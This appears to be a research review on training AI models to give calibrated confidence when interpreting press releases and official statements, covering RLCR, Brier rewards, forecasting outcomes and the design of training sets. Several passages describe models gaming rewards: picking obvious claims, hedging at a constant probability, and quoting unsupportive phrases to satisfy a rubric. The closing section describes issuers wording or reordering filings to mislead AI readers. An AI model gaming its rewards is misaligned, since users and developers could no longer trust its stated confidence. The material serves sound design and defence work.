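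If a model can choose which claims to make about a press release, RLCR also rewards it for choosing obvious ones. "Harlow issued a statement" earns nearly full marks, while a careful 50 percent estimate about Reyes earns only 0.25. The developer should therefore fix the list of claims in advance and require a probability for each. The Brier score is then enough without the correctness term.

### Results and later work

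On the multi-fact questions, RLCR produced a much lower calibration error than correctness training and almost the same accuracy, 62 percent compared with 63. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 after correctness training but still large. A model trained on trivia may therefore need separate training on official statements.

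In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that calibration training can improve a model's average calibration without teaching it which answers to doubt. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts what a model already does, so a model that almost never says "20 percent" gets little chance to learn when it should. After RLCR training on maths, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

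Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, using examples spread evenly over the range of confidence. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100 percent if right and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds 60 percent of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80 percent and a wrong one gets 30 percent. This improved all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. A training set for subtext would likewise need many claims that deserve 10 or 30 percent confidence.

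### Confidence in longer answers

An explanation of the Harlow statement makes several claims, so a single confidence level for the whole answer is not much use. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines an answer as calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Across many cases where readers of such answers put the chance of job cuts at 80 percent, cuts should follow about 80 percent of the time. The assistant can therefore write "probably" instead of a number. During training, a model would likely have to stand in for the reader, and it might interpret "probably" differently than people do.

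Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims with a confidence for each. They found that a Brier reward gave a weak signal, because long answers differ far more in what they claim than in how well calibrated they are. They switched to preference training on pairs of answers that made the same claims and differed only in the confidence and the reasoning about it. The preferred answer was the one whose confidence fitted the evidence. This avoids much of the danger of ordinary preference training, since a witty answer gains no advantage.

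This step reduced the calibration error on biographies from 0.438 to 0.195. The finished model got 66 percent of its claims right, compared with 46 percent for the original, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.189 compared with 0.124. On another test, the calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136.

Liu and Wang also subtracted 0.6 points for every claim the model made, true or false, and gave it 1 point for each true one, so a claim raised the expected score only if it had more than a 60 percent chance of being true. That rule suits a biography, but in an explanation of a press release it would lead the model to leave out a 50 percent chance that the board pushed Reyes out, which the user may need to know about.

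*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards a model when the confidence expressed in each sentence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. A separate Brier reward measures how well the average confidence matches whether the whole answer is correct. Both are necessary, because a model that always interprets a ministry's statements as lies could earn the first reward by expressing high confidence, even when that interpretation is wrong.

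### Outcomes and rubrics as rewards

Researchers already use real events to train forecasting models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score of each forecast as the reward. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model forecasts events that have not happened yet and gets its reward once the outcomes are known. Its accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

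*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that long training on outcomes can push a model towards forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, which it regards as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that rationalises the result. For example, if a model predicts a fee rise based on an unfounded story about a secret decision, and the fee does rise, both the forecast and the story earn a high reward.

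A rubric, or marking scheme, can reward the reasoning instead. For a press release, it could check that the answer quotes the words behind each inference, gives the main rival reading and doesn't invent facts. This feedback is immediate and covers motives that no later event will reveal. But a model can learn to satisfy the rubric by quoting a phrase that doesn't support its inference. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that earlier work had not settled which criteria suit forecasting.

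A sensible approach would judge resolved claims by what happened, unresolved claims by the experts' average probability, and the supporting evidence by a rubric.

### Designing the training set

If every training statement containing "roles will be affected" was followed by redundancies, a model would learn that the phrase means redundancies and ignore the rest of the text. The training set therefore needs matched statements containing the same phrase, some where it has a hidden meaning and some where it doesn't.

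| Phrase | With subtext | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Roles will be affected" | The company gives no details and later cuts jobs. | Staff are moving to another office, and the company guarantees every job. |
| "No current plans" | Last year the ministry promised not to raise the fee. | The ministry has used the sentence for ten years without raising the fee. |
| "Transition to an advisory role" | The chief executive leaves at once, with no successor. | The company announced the retirement a year ago and has named a successor. |

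Real statements make the best training examples because they have real outcomes. Where no close match exists, a language model could write one. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses models to write altered versions of earnings calls and test how particular wording affects analysts' expectations. An invented announcement has no outcome to observe, so experts would have to set its training target.

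The training statements, like those in a test set, should be balanced across issuers. They should come from several AI developers as well as other issuers, and those developers should include the one training the model. If the panel's estimates still differ between parties with the same record, the developer can swap the party names and train the model to give the same estimate with either name.

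The outcomes should also postdate the model's training data, or the model may remember a fee rise instead of inferring it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) followed this rule with 2,113 training questions from a prediction market and tested the model on questions that settled even later. When the model searched the web, filters blocked certain sites, removed material published after each question's cut-off date and checked every remaining result for leaks.

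Hedging is harder to prevent. Suppose half of all ministries raise a fee after 50 percent of such statements and the other half after 10 percent. A model that always answers 30 percent has a Brier score of 0.21, and one that checks each ministry's record scores 0.17. This difference is small, so a model may need many examples to learn to check. A reward based only on calibration error would be worse, because the constant answer has a calibration error of zero. The set should include many claims that warrant a firm answer, such as Reyes leaving the top job.

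### What has been tested on official statements

| Part of the design | Tested on official or corporate statements? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on structured reasoning | Yes, by Yao and colleagues, for classifying Federal Reserve texts |
| Training a small classifier to spot evasion | Yes, in EvasionBench, on earnings calls |
| Simulating disagreement among readers | Yes, by Collodel, on central bank press conferences, but without further training |
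| Training on the spread of experts' judgements | No, mainly on images and short language tasks |
| Preference pairs that differ only in confidence | No, on factual answers such as biographies |
| RLCR | No, on factual questions and maths |
| Outcome rewards | No, on forecasting questions about events |
| Matched statements with balanced issuers | No |

The successful tests on official texts scored labels or measured disagreement. None of these studies trained an assistant to write a faithful explanation of a press release. The full combination is also untested.

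### When issuers write for machines

Issuers could also adapt their statements to a trained assistant. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* describes research by Jiang, Cao and colleagues on companies whose filings attract many automated downloads. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial texts, and many investors' programs came to use such lists. Companies with more machine readers then avoided the listed words more than other companies did, relative to words that only general dictionaries treat as negative. Their executives' speech also scored as more positive and excited in voice-analysis software.

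Replacing single words is less effective against language models, but they have other weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Its most concrete example is a University of Chicago class in which students try to get a more favourable reading by reordering a filing without rewriting it, because some models give less weight to the middle of a document.

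Writing for machines can also make statements clearer. The law firm Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* advises companies to replace "We expect growth to continue" with a specific range and the reasons for it. It also advises them to be honest on earnings calls, since investors use AI to look for evasiveness.

The greater risk is that an issuer can test a statement before publishing it. Collodel suggests that central banks could use simulated traders to find wording that causes less confusion. Harlow could similarly test 20 versions of its announcement on a popular assistant and publish the one least likely to make the assistant infer job cuts.

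A developer can prepare for this by training on reordered and reworded versions of the same announcement and penalising the model if its estimate changes when the facts have not. The model should also learn to rely on evidence the issuer can't easily reword, such as budgets, regulatory filings and past behaviour. If Harlow uses a new phrase that the assistant doesn't recognise and then cuts jobs, the developer can add the phrase and its outcome to the next training set.
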